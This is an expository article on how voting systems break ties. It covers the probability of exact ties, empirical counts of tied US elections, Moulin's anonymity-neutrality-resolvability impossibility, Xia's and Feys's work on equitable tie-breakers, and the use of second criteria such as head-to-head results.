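# How voting systems break ties: designs, fairness and arbitrary choice

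## What a tie is and how often elections produce one

An election ends in a tie when two or more candidates finish level in the count and there are too few seats for all of them. Electoral laws mostly break ties by one of five methods: a second reading of the ballots for some further difference between the tied candidates, an order of candidates fixed before the count, a casting vote by a designated person, a draw by lot, or a new election. Each method either favours somebody, leaves something to chance or requires a second trip to the polls, and each can slightly change which ballot best serves a voter's interests. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has exact terms for these drawbacks.

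### Basic terms

Suppose four voters choose between two candidates, a and b. Voters 1 and 2 vote for a, and voters 3 and 4 vote for b. The *profile*, the full list of ballots cast, is (a, a, b, b). A *voting rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into a winner or a set of tied winners. Majority rule turns (a, a, a, b) into a, and (a, a, b, b) into the tied set {a, b}.

A *resolute rule* always names exactly one winner. "Elect b if b has more votes, otherwise elect a" is resolute, and it picks a from the profile above. A *tie-breaker* picks one winner from the tied candidates a voting rule returns, so any voting rule becomes resolute once it has a tie-breaker attached. Majority rule plus alphabetical order is exactly the resolute rule just quoted. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026), a study of insincere voting, builds single-winner rules in this way, with a ranking of the candidates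 to settle ties. (A draw by lot also leaves one winner, but the profile no longer determines who it is.)

*Anonymity* means treating voters equally, so that swapping who cast which ballot never changes the result. If voters 1 and 3 trade ballots, the profile becomes (b, a, a, b). The totals are still two each, so majority rule still returns {a, b}. But if voter 1 settles all ties, the trade changes the winner from a to b, so this tie-breaker fails anonymity.

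A *neutral* voting rule treats candidates equally, so renaming them on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Swapping the names a and b turns the profile (a, a, b, b) into (b, b, a, a), so a neutral rule that elected a from the first profile must elect b from the second. Alphabetical order elects a both times, so it isn't neutral. *The River Method* (2025), which studies a voting rule called River, notes that every tie-breaker without a random element must violate either neutrality or anonymity, the equal treatment of voters. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general version that also covers chess tournaments and sports leagues.

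With more than two candidates there are many voting rules to choose from, and three of them matter most for ties.

- Under *plurality*, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.
- Under the *Borda count*, each voter ranks all the candidates. With four candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0, and the highest total wins.
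- *Copeland's rule* uses *head-to-head contests*, which compare two candidates by how many voters rank each above the other. A candidate gets one point per head-to-head win, and the most points wins. (Versions differ on what a level contest is worth. Half a point is common.)

These rules can each elect a different candidate from the same ballots. In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, plurality elects a, who has the most first places (8), Borda elects b, who has the highest Borda score (44), and Copeland elects c, who beats every rival head-to-head.

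Whether an election is tied therefore depends on both the voting rule and the profile. In another example from the same entry, two of five voters rank the candidates a, d, b, c; two rank them b, d, a, c; and one ranks them c, a, b, d. Under plurality, a and b tie with two votes each. Under Borda, a wins with 10 points to b's 9, and a also wins all three of its head-to-head contests.

Copeland's rule also produces ties, because it ignores the size of each victory. For example, three voters might have the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. This is the smallest *Condorcet cycle*, a profile in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Every head-to-head contest has a 2–1 winner, but each candidate wins once, so all three tie.

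### Three situations that go by the name of tie

In the simplest kind of tie, the final, agreed count gives two candidates the same total. The theory of tie-breaking is entirely about this case.

Vote counts are uncertain, and the margin in an election can be smaller than the counting error. Lucas (2026) collects American cases in *Think Your Vote Doesn't Matter?*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal. In a 2022 Democratic primary for a Connecticut House seat, a first recount gave Jack Hennessy a one-vote win, a second gave Marcus Brown a two-vote win, and a judge ordered a new primary. In New Hampshire that year, a recount turned a one-vote lead into a 970–970 tie, while in North Carolina a recount found one more vote for a candidate who had tied at 3,145. In Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, a successful ballot challenge during a 2026 recount turned a tied mayoral race into a one-vote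 win (Keller and Wermus, *Spring Lake Park mayor race*, 2026).

If a recount can move the margin by several votes, a reported tie and a reported one-vote win are almost the same evidence about what voters marked on their ballots. Yet the law sends a tie to a coin toss or a new election, while a one-vote lead wins outright. This is a reason to be a bit suspicious of the idea that an exact tie shows something special about what the electorate wants.

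When an election fills several seats, a tie needs breaking only if it falls at the cut-off between winning and losing. If five candidates compete for three council seats and receive 900, 900, 500, 400 and 200 votes, the tie between the two leaders doesn't matter because both win seats. If the totals are instead 900, 700, 500, 500 and 200, the tie for third place must be broken. A tie at the cut-off is more likely when more candidates finish near it. Nine municipal council races in North Carolina tied on a single day in 2015, according to the Public Interest Legal Foundation's *788 American Elections (and Counting) Ended in Ties, Close Results* (2022). The foundation, a conservative legal group that keeps a database of tied races, attributes this to voters choosing several candidates at once.

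A congressional primary in 2024 also produced a tie. California sends the top two finishers to the November ballot whatever their party, and in the 16th District two candidates tied for second place with 30,249 votes each. *Counts, Recounts and 'Bucket Draws'* (Lucas, 2024) calls this a tied election for Congress, though neither candidate tied with the leader. After a recount that rejected some ballots and admitted others, Evan Low took second place by five votes (Public Interest Legal Foundation, 2024).

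### The chance of an exact tie

Suppose an even number n of voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. There are 2ⁿ equally likely profiles. The tied ones are those in which exactly n/2 voters choose a, so the chance of a tie is the number of ways to pick n/2 voters out of n, divided by 2ⁿ. For large n this is very close to

√(2/(πn)).

The approximation is good even for small electorates. With ten voters, the exact chance of a tie is 24.6% and the formula gives 25.2%. The chance is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so an electorate a hundred times larger is a tenth as likely to tie.

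For n = 2,802, the formula gives a tie probability of about 1.5%. That was the combined vote for the two candidates in Spring Lake Park, who had 1,401 votes each before the recount (Sanders, *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag*, 2026). Two candidates cannot tie if n is odd, so the probability is half as large when the turnout is not known in advance.

The chance of a tie is very sensitive to the fairness of the coin. If each voter chooses a with probability p, the chance is the fair-coin figure multiplied by (4p(1 − p)) raised to the power n/2. With p = 0.51, the multiplier is 0.9996 raised to the power 1,401, or about 0.57, and the chance of a tie falls to about 0.9%. With p = 0.55, the multiplier is 0.99 raised to the same power, which is less than one in a million, and the chance of a tie falls to about one in 86 million.

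Individual voters need not be undecided for a tie to be plausible, as long as the electorate as a whole is balanced. Suppose half of the 2,802 voters choose a with probability 0.9 and the other half choose b with probability 0.9. The expected result is still level, but the total varies less around it than if every voter flipped a fair coin, so a tie is more likely, at about 2.5%.

*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) calculates how often ties occur when voters rank all of three or more candidates. If all rankings are equally likely, ties under plurality, Borda and most other common rules become rarer at the same 1/√n rate, where n is the number of voters. Three-way ties under plurality and Borda decline faster, at a rate of 1/n. Copeland's rule is an exception. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, it ties exactly when there is a Condorcet cycle, and the chance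 of a cycle approaches about 9% as the number of voters grows.

Researchers have widely criticised the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, and Xia replaces it with a more flexible one. An imagined adversary chooses how each voter leans, within limits, and each ballot then gets some independent noise. For the rules Xia studies, the highest chance of a tie that the adversary can achieve is zero, shrinks exponentially as n grows (as with the 0.55 coin), or shrinks like a power of n (as with the fair coin). The same three possibilities apply to the lowest chance.

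Xia also counted ties in PrefLib, a public library of real ranking data. Borda produced ties in 1.6% of cases, Copeland in 2.6%, and the veto rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, in 31.3%. The veto figure is high mostly because of small groups. When there are more candidates than voters, several candidates are bound to tie with no last places.

### Why real electorates do not behave like coins

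Landslides happen in places of every size, but under the fair-coin model, large elections would be extremely close in percentage terms. With a million voters, the winner would rarely get more than 50.1%.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Gelman, Katz and Bafumi fitted the curve c·n^β to the winning margin, as a share of the vote, where n is the number of voters. β would be −0.5 if each voter tossed a coin independently, and 0 if the number of voters made no difference to the margin. For state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, they found β = −0.16. Their estimates for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

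Their explanation is that voters move together. A recession or a scandal shifts thousands of people in the same direction at once, so the errors do not cancel as they would in independent coin tosses. Their simulation supports this, and I think it settles the matter for presidential voting.

They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted each year's votes so that the national result was 50%, and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. This removed every national, regional and state swing, and β was −0.494, almost exactly the coin-tossing value of −0.5.

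With n voters, possible vote shares are 1/n apart, so the chance of a tie is about f(0.5)/n, where f(0.5) is the probability density of the vote share at one half. If each voter chooses by a fair coin flip, that density grows with √n, which gives the 1/√n formula again. If the spread of vote shares is about the same in large and small places, the density is constant and the chance of a tie falls like 1/n.

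A tie is much less likely if p, the probability that a voter picks a given candidate, varies from election to election than if it is always 0.50, as in the fair-coin model. Gelman and colleagues mention this simple extension but consider it still too limited. If p averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of a tie among 2,802 voters drops from 1.5% to about 0.28%. With 280,200 voters, it drops from about 1 in 660 to about 1 in 35,000.

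### How often ties actually happen

*The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2003) is the standard measurement of ties and one-vote margins in American legislative elections. It covers more than 16,000 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1898 and 1992, and about 40,000 state legislative elections between 1968 and 1989. In the congressional elections, one in every 89,000 votes went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. In the state elections, it was one in every 15,000. One-vote margins were rarer in larger elections.

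These rates are per vote and combine ties with one-vote wins. Election Academy's *Heads, I Win*, a blog post quoting the political scientist Stephen Pettigrew, reports that the study found no exact ties for federal office and two for state legislatures, in a Rhode Island Senate race in 1978 and a New Mexico House race in 1980. That is about one tie per 20,000 state legislative races. A model that treats each vote as a fair coin flip would predict about 70 ties in those 40,000 races, even if every race had drawn 50,000 votes, a high turnout for a state legislative seat.

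The post treats those two as the only state legislative ties ever, which is wrong because the sample stops in 1989. A Wyoming House race tied at 1,941 votes each in 1994, and a Virginia House of Delegates race tied at 11,608 each in 2017. No US House general election has tied since 1898, according to Walker's *Why marbles, playing cards, and ping pong balls decide so many local Pennsylvania races*, and no US Senate race has ever tied.

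Ties are much more common in elections for local offices. Walker reports about 150 tied races in a single year in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, 95% of them for inspector of elections, a type of polling-place worker. Often nobody files to run for such a post, so one write-in vote can win it, and two people with one write-in vote each are tied. In the borough of Mountville, 26 people with one vote each went into the draw for tax collector.

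No official body keeps a national count of tied elections in the United States. Journalists usually quote a tally by the Public Interest Legal Foundation, which uses it to argue that a single illegal ballot can change a result. The foundation's *Tied Elections* (2024) reports 516 ties as of November 2022 and 602 as of March 2024. By August 2026 the foundation had counted 1,371 ties since 1992 and 530 races won by one vote.

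There are good reasons not to read this as a rate:

- The foundation attributes 403 ties to the 2022 election cycle and only 26 to 2023. Odd years have fewer elections, but a drop of that size probably has more to do with which offices the researchers looked at.
- It is surely too low for small offices. The foundation lists at least 468 ties in Pennsylvania since 2017, while Lancaster County had about 150 in one year and Westmoreland County had hundreds among poll workers alone. The Public Interest Legal Foundation's *Tracking Elections that Ended in Ties & Close Results* says openly that the list is not exhaustive.
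- The mix is odd. A one-vote margin can fall either way, so among ordinary two-candidate races one-vote wins should be about twice as common as ties. The tally has more than twice as many ties as one-vote wins. Ties make the local news and force officials to hold a draw, and a 1–0 write-in victory does neither.

A count for one state, from the other side of politics, is at least similar in size. The Center for American Progress' *The Power of One Vote*, from a progressive advocacy group, reports 18 tied local contests in Ohio in November 2021, six of them ballot measures.

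Multi-way ties are common in these tiny races, and the law does not always cover them. Xia points to Alabama, where the code requires the sheriff to draw lots when "the two highest candidates" for a county office tie, but does not cover three-way ties.

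## Why no rule can treat everyone alike and always name one winner

Alabama could close the gap in its code by adding a sentence on three-way ties. A harder problem affects every tie-breaking law, however carefully drafted. If the ballots alone must determine the winner, no voting rule is anonymous, neutral and resolute for every number of voters and candidates. Researchers call a rule with all three properties an *ANR rule* (the R stands for "resolvability") and this result the ANR impossibility. Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, suggests that the result has no grander name because it is so basic and its proof so short.

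### Two voters and two candidates

Voter 1 votes for a and voter 2 votes for b, so the profile is (a, b). Suppose that an ANR rule exists.

1. The rule is resolute, so it elects exactly one candidate from (a, b). Say it elects a.
2. Swap the names a and b on every ballot. The profile becomes (b, a). The rule is neutral, so the winner's name changes too, and the rule elects b from (b, a).
3. Go back to (a, b) and let the two voters trade ballots. The profile again becomes (b, a). The rule is anonymous, so the trade makes no difference, and the rule elects a from (b, a).
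4. The rule therefore elects both a and b from the same profile, which contradicts the assumption that it is resolute.

If the rule elects b in the first step, the same argument works with the letters swapped. The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works internally, so it applies however complicated the rule is.

The argument also applies to New Hampshire's 970–970 tie, because swapping the two names on all 1,940 ballots has the same effect as 970 pairs of opposing voters trading ballots. So with two candidates, no ANR rule exists for any even number of voters, but majority rule is an ANR rule for any odd number.

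Dropping any one requirement removes the contradiction. Majority rule alone leaves the tie unresolved, alphabetical order gives up neutrality, and letting voter 1 decide gives up anonymity. However, Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) show in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* that a two-candidate rule without anonymity can still give all voters equal influence for most electorates with an even number of voters. The impossibility proof also assumes that the profile determines the winner, so it does not cover random draws.

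### The three-voter cycle

The symmetry is obvious in the two-voter tie. It is less obvious in the Condorcet cycle with the ballots a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, because every head-to-head contest has a winner.

If three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab, then renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a turns their ballots into bca, cab and abc. These are the same three ballots, cast by different voters. If an anonymous, neutral and resolute (ANR) rule elects a from the original ballots, neutrality requires it to elect b after the renaming, while anonymity requires it to elect a again. The same contradiction follows if it elects b or c.

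Swapping only a and b would not work here, because it turns the ballot a, b, c into b, a, c, which nobody cast. The voters distinguish a from b, since two of the three prefer a. But each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other, and the renaming moves each candidate into the next one's position.

Both proofs rename the candidates in a way that leaves the pile of ballots unchanged. Such a renaming is a *symmetry* of the profile. If a symmetry renames x as another candidate y, an ANR rule can't elect x, because neutrality would require it to elect y after the renaming, while anonymity would require it to elect x again, since the ballots are the same. So an ANR rule can elect only a candidate whom every symmetry leaves in place. Xia calls such a candidate a fixed-point decision, but we will use the shorter word "eligible". Neither the two-voter tie nor the Condorcet cycle has an eligible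 candidate.

An ANR rule exists for a given number of voters and candidates exactly when every profile has an eligible candidate. One can build the rule by choosing an eligible candidate for any profile, choosing the corresponding candidate in every renamed version of that profile, and repeating this for the profiles that remain.

### Moulin's condition

In 1983, the economist Hervé Moulin worked out exactly when such a profile exists. With m candidates and n voters, there is no ANR rule if and only if m is a sum of divisors of n, each greater than 1. The sum may have only one term, and it may repeat a divisor.

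- With m = 2 and n even, 2 is itself a divisor of n, so no ANR rule exists.
- With m = 3 and n = 3, 3 is a divisor of 3, so no ANR rule exists. The Condorcet cycle is the profile responsible.
- With m = 5 and n = 6, the divisors above 1 are 2, 3 and 6. Since 5 = 2 + 3, no ANR rule exists.
- With m = 3 and n = 4, the divisors above 1 are 2 and 4. No sum of 2s and 4s equals 3, so an ANR rule exists.

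The case of five candidates and six voters shows why sums matter. Put a and b in one group and c, d, e in another. Consider the renaming that swaps a with b and moves c to d, d to e, and e to c. Start from the ballot a, b, c, d, e and apply the renaming again and again. This produces six different ballots before the first one returns:

- a, b, c, d, e
- b, a, d, e, c
- a, b, e, c, d
- b, a, c, d, e
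- a, b, d, e, c
- b, a, e, c, d

Each of the six voters casts one ballot from the list. The renaming turns each ballot into the next on the list and the last into the first, so the pile stays the same even though every candidate gets a different name. Candidates a and b have three first places each, and c, d and e form a cycle beneath them. With 12 voters, each ballot appears twice. The construction works whenever the number of candidates is a sum of divisors of n, the number of voters, because the number of different ballots it produces (the least common multiple of the group sizes) always divides n.

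To prove the converse, suppose that a profile has no eligible candidate. Any renaming that moves a candidate changes every full ranking, so the symmetries divide the ballots into sets of equal size, with one ballot for each symmetry (counting the renaming that changes nothing). The number of symmetries therefore divides n. The symmetries also divide the candidates into groups whose members they carry into one another. By the orbit-stabilizer theorem, the size of each group divides the number of symmetries, so it also divides n. No group has only one member, because that member would be eligible. So m is a sum of divisors of n, each greater than 1.

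### What an ANR rule may have to elect

With three candidates and four voters, a rule can treat everyone alike and always name one winner, but it must sometimes elect a candidate whom everyone ranks last. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c and the other two rank them b, a, c. Swapping a and b leaves the pile of ballots unchanged, so the rule cannot elect either without favoring one over the other, and it must elect c.

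Economists call a rule *efficient* if it never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. Moulin showed that an efficient rule that is also anonymous, neutral and resolute (ANR) exists exactly when the number of candidates, m, is smaller than the smallest divisor above 1 of the number of voters, n. Equivalently, n and m! have no common divisor above 1, where m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m.

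To see why, let p be the smallest divisor of n above 1. If p is at most m, let p candidates form a cycle at the top of the ballots, as in the Condorcet cycle, and let every voter rank the remaining candidates below them in the same order. A rule that treats everyone alike can't single out one of the top p, so it could only elect one of the remaining candidates, even though every voter prefers any of the top p. In the four-voter example, p is 2 and the cycle is a and b changing places.

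Suppose p, the smallest prime factor of the number of voters n, is greater than the number of candidates m. The number of symmetries of a profile always divides both n and m!, and their only common divisor is then 1, so every profile has only the trivial symmetry. Every candidate is therefore eligible in every profile, and any tie that an anonymous and neutral rule produces can go to one of the tied candidates without unequal treatment.

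Applying both conditions to small numbers of candidates gives this table.

| Candidates | Numbers of voters with an ANR rule | Numbers of voters with an efficient ANR rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | odd | odd |
| 3 | not a multiple of 3 | not a multiple of 2 or 3 |
| 4 | odd | not a multiple of 2 or 3 |
| 5 | not a multiple of 5 or 6 | not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 |
| 6 | not a multiple of 2 or 3 | not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 |

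With five candidates, an efficient ANR rule exists for only 8 of every 30 electorate sizes. A committee of seven could adopt one, but a public election can't rely on one, because nobody knows the turnout when the legislature writes the law, and a single spoiled ballot can change the total to a number for which no such rule exists.

When there are more candidates than voters, any anonymous, neutral and resolute rule has defects even more undesirable than inefficiency, according to a 2015 result of Campbell and Kelly cited in Bubboloni and Gori's *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2019). Bubboloni and Gori's *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) puts the efficiency condition in terms of tie-breaking. The Pareto rule, which returns every candidate except those whom all voters rank below the same other candidate, has an anonymous and neutral tie-breaker only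 under Moulin's stricter condition.

### Ranking all the candidates

A committee sometimes needs to rank all the candidates, for instance when it makes job offers one after another. Bubboloni and Gori proved in 2014 that, with n voters and m candidates, an anonymous and neutral rule that always returns a single ranking exists exactly when n and m! have no common divisor above 1.

The same arithmetic applies to rules that rank all the candidates as to efficient ANR rules, but for a different reason. A winner only has to be a candidate whom the symmetries do not move. A ranking gives every candidate a place, so a symmetry that moves any candidate changes the ranking. In the four-voter example, an ANR rule can avoid the contradiction by electing c, but a ranking must still put a above b or b above a.

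So no such ranking rule exists when m is at least the smallest divisor of n above 1. For example, when m = n = 2, the smallest divisor of n above 1 is 2, which equals m, so no rule should exist. This agrees with the proof for two voters, since ranking two candidates is the same as choosing between them. The introduction to Xia's paper has "greater than" instead of "at least", which would wrongly allow a rule in this case, though its later survey of related work has the correct condition. Feys mistakenly gives the condition for efficient rules as Moulin's general one. The two conditions give different results for three candidates and four voters.

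Bubboloni and Gori regard full anonymity and neutrality as too much to ask of many real committees. Some have a president with more influence than the other members, and some hiring panels give female candidates an advantage. They therefore study rules that treat people alike only within groups. Suppose a committee has seven senior and three junior members, and the rule must treat members alike within each group. A symmetry now has to leave both the seniors' ballots and the juniors' ballots unchanged, so the number of symmetries divides both 7 and 3. It must be 1, so a neutral rule that always returns one ranking exists for any number of candidates. With five seniors and five juniors, no such rule exists once there are five candidates, because each group's ballots could form the same five-way cycle.

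### Breaking symmetry only where every rule must

Even when no ANR rule exists for a given number of voters, a tie-breaker could still treat everyone alike in most of the profiles it is used on. Common tie-breakers don't do this. A fixed order, such as alphabetical order, violates neutrality at every tied profile, including the many that have no symmetry.

Xia starts with a rule that is anonymous and neutral but sometimes returns a tie, and asks how much of this violation is necessary to break the ties. A profile is *problematic* if none of the tied candidates is eligible, so every tie-breaker must violate anonymity or neutrality there. A *most equitable refinement* is the rule plus a tie-breaker that violates neither property at any other profile. This tie-breaker does at least as well as any other at every profile, so the comparison doesn't depend on which profiles are likely. Xia proves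 that a most equitable refinement always exists for the standard kinds of ballot, by choosing an eligible candidate at one profile and making the corresponding choice at every renamed version of it.

The number of such families of profiles grows exponentially with the number of candidates, so nobody can list them all and make a choice for each in advance. Xia's *most-favorable-permutation* method instead makes the choice as each election comes up. It numbers the candidates in a standard way that depends only on the pattern of the ballots, and the eligible tied candidate with the lowest number wins.

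Suppose that two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Under plurality, a and b tie with two votes each. The number of voters, 5, and the number of possible rankings, 3! = 6, have no common divisor above 1, so no way of exchanging the candidates' names produces the same set of ballots. A rule can therefore choose either a or b and still treat all voters alike and all candidates alike.

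The method considers only renamings that turn one of the most common ballots into 1, 2, 3. There are two of them here:

- Renaming a, b, c as 1, 2, 3 gives two ballots 123, two ballots 231 and one ballot 312.
- Renaming b, c, a as 1, 2, 3 gives two ballots 123, one ballot 231 and two ballots 312.

The method then goes through the rankings in numerical order and prefers the pile with more ballots at the first difference. Both piles have two 123 ballots. The first renaming has two 231 ballots and the second has one, so the method uses the first renaming. This makes a 1 and b 2, and a wins.

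The method is neutral because it ignores the candidates' original names. If everyone had called the candidates something else, it would have reached the same numbered pile and chosen the same number. It is anonymous because it uses only how many voters cast each ballot. When two renamings lead to the same best pile, they differ only by a symmetry, and an eligible candidate has the same number under both. If no tied candidate is eligible, the method uses a backup such as a fixed order.

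The method is also fast because it never has to check more renamings than there are voters, even though 13 candidates can be renamed in more than six billion ways.

"Most equitable" refers only to anonymity and neutrality, and the method can make choices that seem odd by other standards. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, c, b, and the other three rank them b, a, c; b, c, a; and c, b, a. Again a and b tie, with two first places each. The only ballot that appears twice is a, c, b, so a becomes 1 and wins. But three of the five voters prefer b to a. The method elects a because a's supporters happen to agree on the order of the other two candidates. The opposite convention, under which the highest number wins, would be just as neutral.

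The problematic profiles are extremely rare when voters rank all m candidates and the number of voters, n, is large. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, compares breaking ties by a fixed order with breaking them by the most common ranking voters submitted, if there is a single one. Under the same kind of adversarial model as in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, the chance that a fixed order violates anonymity or neutrality falls like n^(−1/2) for many common rules. With the most common ranking, the chance falls like n^(−m!/4), which is n^(−6) for four candidates. No tie-breaker can make it fall faster when m is even.

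The exponent is 6 because 12 pairs of counts must match, each with a chance of order 1/√n. A symmetry that swaps candidates in pairs groups the 24 possible rankings of four candidates into 12 pairs, and the two rankings in each pair must have exactly the same number of ballots. If 1,000 voters pick their rankings at random, plurality produces a tie about 3% of the time, while the chance that the ballots have any symmetry is about one in a quadrillion.

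All of this depends on voters giving full rankings. In most American elections each voter just marks a name, so only their totals distinguish the candidates, and two candidates with the same total are always interchangeable. A 970–970 tie between two candidates is problematic no matter how large the electorate is, and Xia's method can only pass it to the backup.

Less informative ballots also make the impossibility more common. With five candidates and seven voters, an ANR rule exists if the voters rank everyone, because the only divisor of 7 above 1 is 7. If each voter marks only one name, two candidates can get two votes apiece and the other three one vote apiece. Every candidate is then tied with another, so nobody is eligible.

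Xia applies this to New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, in which 13 candidates qualified, nearly a million people voted, and each voter could rank from one to five candidates. If exactly a million people voted and each ranked only one candidate, seven candidates could get 76,924 votes each and the other six 76,922 each, so every candidate would be tied with at least one other. By Xia's theorem, no ANR rule exists for this kind of election when at least 85 people vote.

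It is also harder to tell who is eligible when ballots are not full rankings. If each voter approves two candidates, for example, the election can be drawn as a network in which candidates are points and each ballot is a line between two of them. The symmetries of the election are then the symmetries of this network. In *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules*, Xia (2024) proves that deciding whether such an election has an eligible candidate is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. No polynomial-time method for graph isomorphism is known, but László Babai found a method that is only slightly slower, and Xia builds a tie-breaker on it. The tie-breaker also reports whether it could treat everyone alike in that election, so voters can see when the choice was arbitrary.

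### Candidates that the data cannot tell apart

Feys's theory, from May 2026, applies to any set of things to rank, not just candidates. It starts from a set of standings with ties and some further data, such as game results or ballots. Feys uses "anonymity" to mean equal treatment of the things ranked, which in voting corresponds to neutrality. The theory also treats voters equally, because the data for an election consist only of how many voters cast each ballot.

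Two tied candidates are indistinguishable if the candidates can be renamed so that one gets the other's name while the standings and the data stay the same. Feys proves three theorems about indistinguishable candidates.

Feys's impossibility theorem covers tie-breakers that return a complete ranking. If even one possible input contains two indistinguishable candidates, no such tie-breaker is anonymous in Feys's sense. The proof uses a renaming that changes one candidate, x, into another, y, but leaves the input unchanged. An anonymous tie-breaker would have to return a ranking that the renaming also leaves unchanged. If x is above y in that ranking, and the renaming changes y into z, then y must be above z, and so on. Repeating the renaming eventually leads back to x, so x would have to rank above itself, which is impossible.

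Feys presents this theorem as sharper than the earlier results because it needs no arithmetic on the numbers of voters and candidates. It avoids the arithmetic by letting the number of ballots vary. An election in which nobody votes is perfectly symmetric, and Feys uses this case to show that the theorem applies to voting. Moulin's condition and Bubboloni and Gori's apply to a fixed number of voters and show which committees escape the impossibility. A committee of five choosing among three candidates can never produce a symmetric profile, and Feys's theorem does not rule out a fair tie-breaker for that committee alone.

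In the uniqueness theorem, a tie-breaker may leave some ties unbroken. It divides the candidates into groups, and the members of each group remain tied. Feys requires that indistinguishable candidates stay together and that distinguishable ones end up in different groups. Only the division into groups of indistinguishable candidates meets both requirements. The theorem is close to true by definition, since the two requirements together already describe that division. Xia's work uses the same groups, and a candidate is eligible exactly when it is alone in its group.

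Feys gives an example of why anonymity alone does not settle the division. In it, the only symmetry swaps a with b and c with d at the same time. A tie-breaker could put a and c in one group and b and d in the other. The symmetry exchanges these two groups, so the division satisfies anonymity. But it separates a from b, even though nothing in the data distinguishes them.

The decomposition theorem describes tie-breakers that return a complete ranking and keep each group together in it. Each consists of the unique division plus two choices, an order of the groups that are tied with one another and an order of the candidates within each group. Feys calls these choices a completion and regards them as arbitrary. In a Condorcet cycle, all three candidates form one group, so the completion is one of the six orders of a, b and c. The same kind of tie occurs in a football league if a beats b, b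 beats c and c beats a by one goal each, and all three beat d by one goal. Goal difference and head-to-head results can't separate the top three, so the league has to use something outside the results, such as a coin toss or the order of an earlier draw.

The claim that the order is arbitrary is convincing within a group but too strong for the order of the groups themselves. In one of Feys's examples, eight voters cast ballots, two for each of the rankings a, b, c, d; b, a, c, d; a, b, d, c; and b, a, d, c. The standings are all level, and the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. Feys counts eight possible complete rankings and considers none better justified than the others. But every voter prefers both a and b to both c and d, so nothing in the ballots supports the four rankings that put c and d on top. Symmetry can show that the ballots contain no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Where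 the ballots distinguish two tied candidates, as in the five-voter election in which a and b tied but three voters preferred b, they may contain a good reason to choose one of them.

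## Using the ballots again: second criteria

A tie can be broken by a *second criterion*, which uses more information from the same ballots. It might compare the tied candidates head-to-head or count their first places. As long as the criterion treats voters and candidates equally, the rule stays anonymous and neutral. But it needs ballots that hold more than one name, and it cannot separate two candidates if swapping them, perhaps along with other candidates, leaves the same collection of ballots.

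### One tie, four second criteria

Suppose three voters rank the candidates x, y, z, one ranks them y, z, x, and one ranks them y, x, z. Under the Borda count, x gets two points from each of the first three voters and one from the last, for a total of 7. Candidate y also gets 7, with one point from each of the first three voters and two from each of the others. Candidate z gets 1.

| Candidate | Borda score | First places | Last places | Head-to-head wins |
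|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A head-to-head contest between the tied candidates elects x, because three of the five voters prefer x to y. Choosing the candidate with the most first places also elects x, but choosing the one with the fewest last places elects y, because nobody ranks y last.

The fourth criterion, *second-order Copeland*, comes from chess tournaments. It gives each tied candidate the sum of the Copeland scores of the opponents they beat, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Here x gets 1, having beaten y, whose Copeland score is 1, and z, whose score is 0. Candidate y beat only z and gets 0, so x wins. The criterion was designed for ties under Copeland's rule, where it also makes manipulation harder to compute.

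With three candidates, breaking a two-way Borda tie by most first places never picks the same winner as breaking it by fewest last places. A candidate's Borda score is twice the number of first places plus the number of second places. Since each of the n voters ranks the candidate first, second or last, this equals n plus first places minus last places. Two tied candidates therefore have the same difference between first and last places (3 − 1 and 2 − 0 in the example). If one has more first places, it also has more last places, so the two criteria pick different candidates. Otherwise, neither criterion breaks the tie.

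The case for the head-to-head contest is that it ignores z, who has no chance of winning. If z had not run, x would have beaten y by 3 to 2 under any sensible rule. The tie exists only because one voter put z between y and x, which lowered x's score by a point. A supporter of the Borda count would answer that z's position is useful information, because a voter who ranks z between y and x probably prefers y to x more strongly than a voter who ranks them next to each other. The ballots can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on why the group chose the Borda count.

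### Why the order of criteria has to come first

Each of these criteria is itself a voting rule. The head-to-head contest is majority rule between the tied candidates, counting first places is plurality, and counting last places is the veto rule. A group that adopts one of them as a second criterion is therefore using two voting rules, with the second applied only when the first produces a tie.

The order of the criteria matters even when no candidates are tied. In the 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, b has the highest Borda score, but c beats every rival head-to-head. A rule that applies the Borda count first and then head-to-head results elects b. *Black's rule* elects c, because it chooses a candidate who beats every rival and uses the Borda count only if there is none.

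In the five-voter tie, "first places, then last places" elects x and "last places, then first places" elects y. Anyone who writes the list after seeing the ballots can therefore choose the winner and give a respectable reason for it. Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) point out in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* that many elections leave the tie-breaking rule unspecified or ambiguous, which makes this possible. They also show that when the only tie comes at the end of the count, the chair only has to pick one of the tied candidates.

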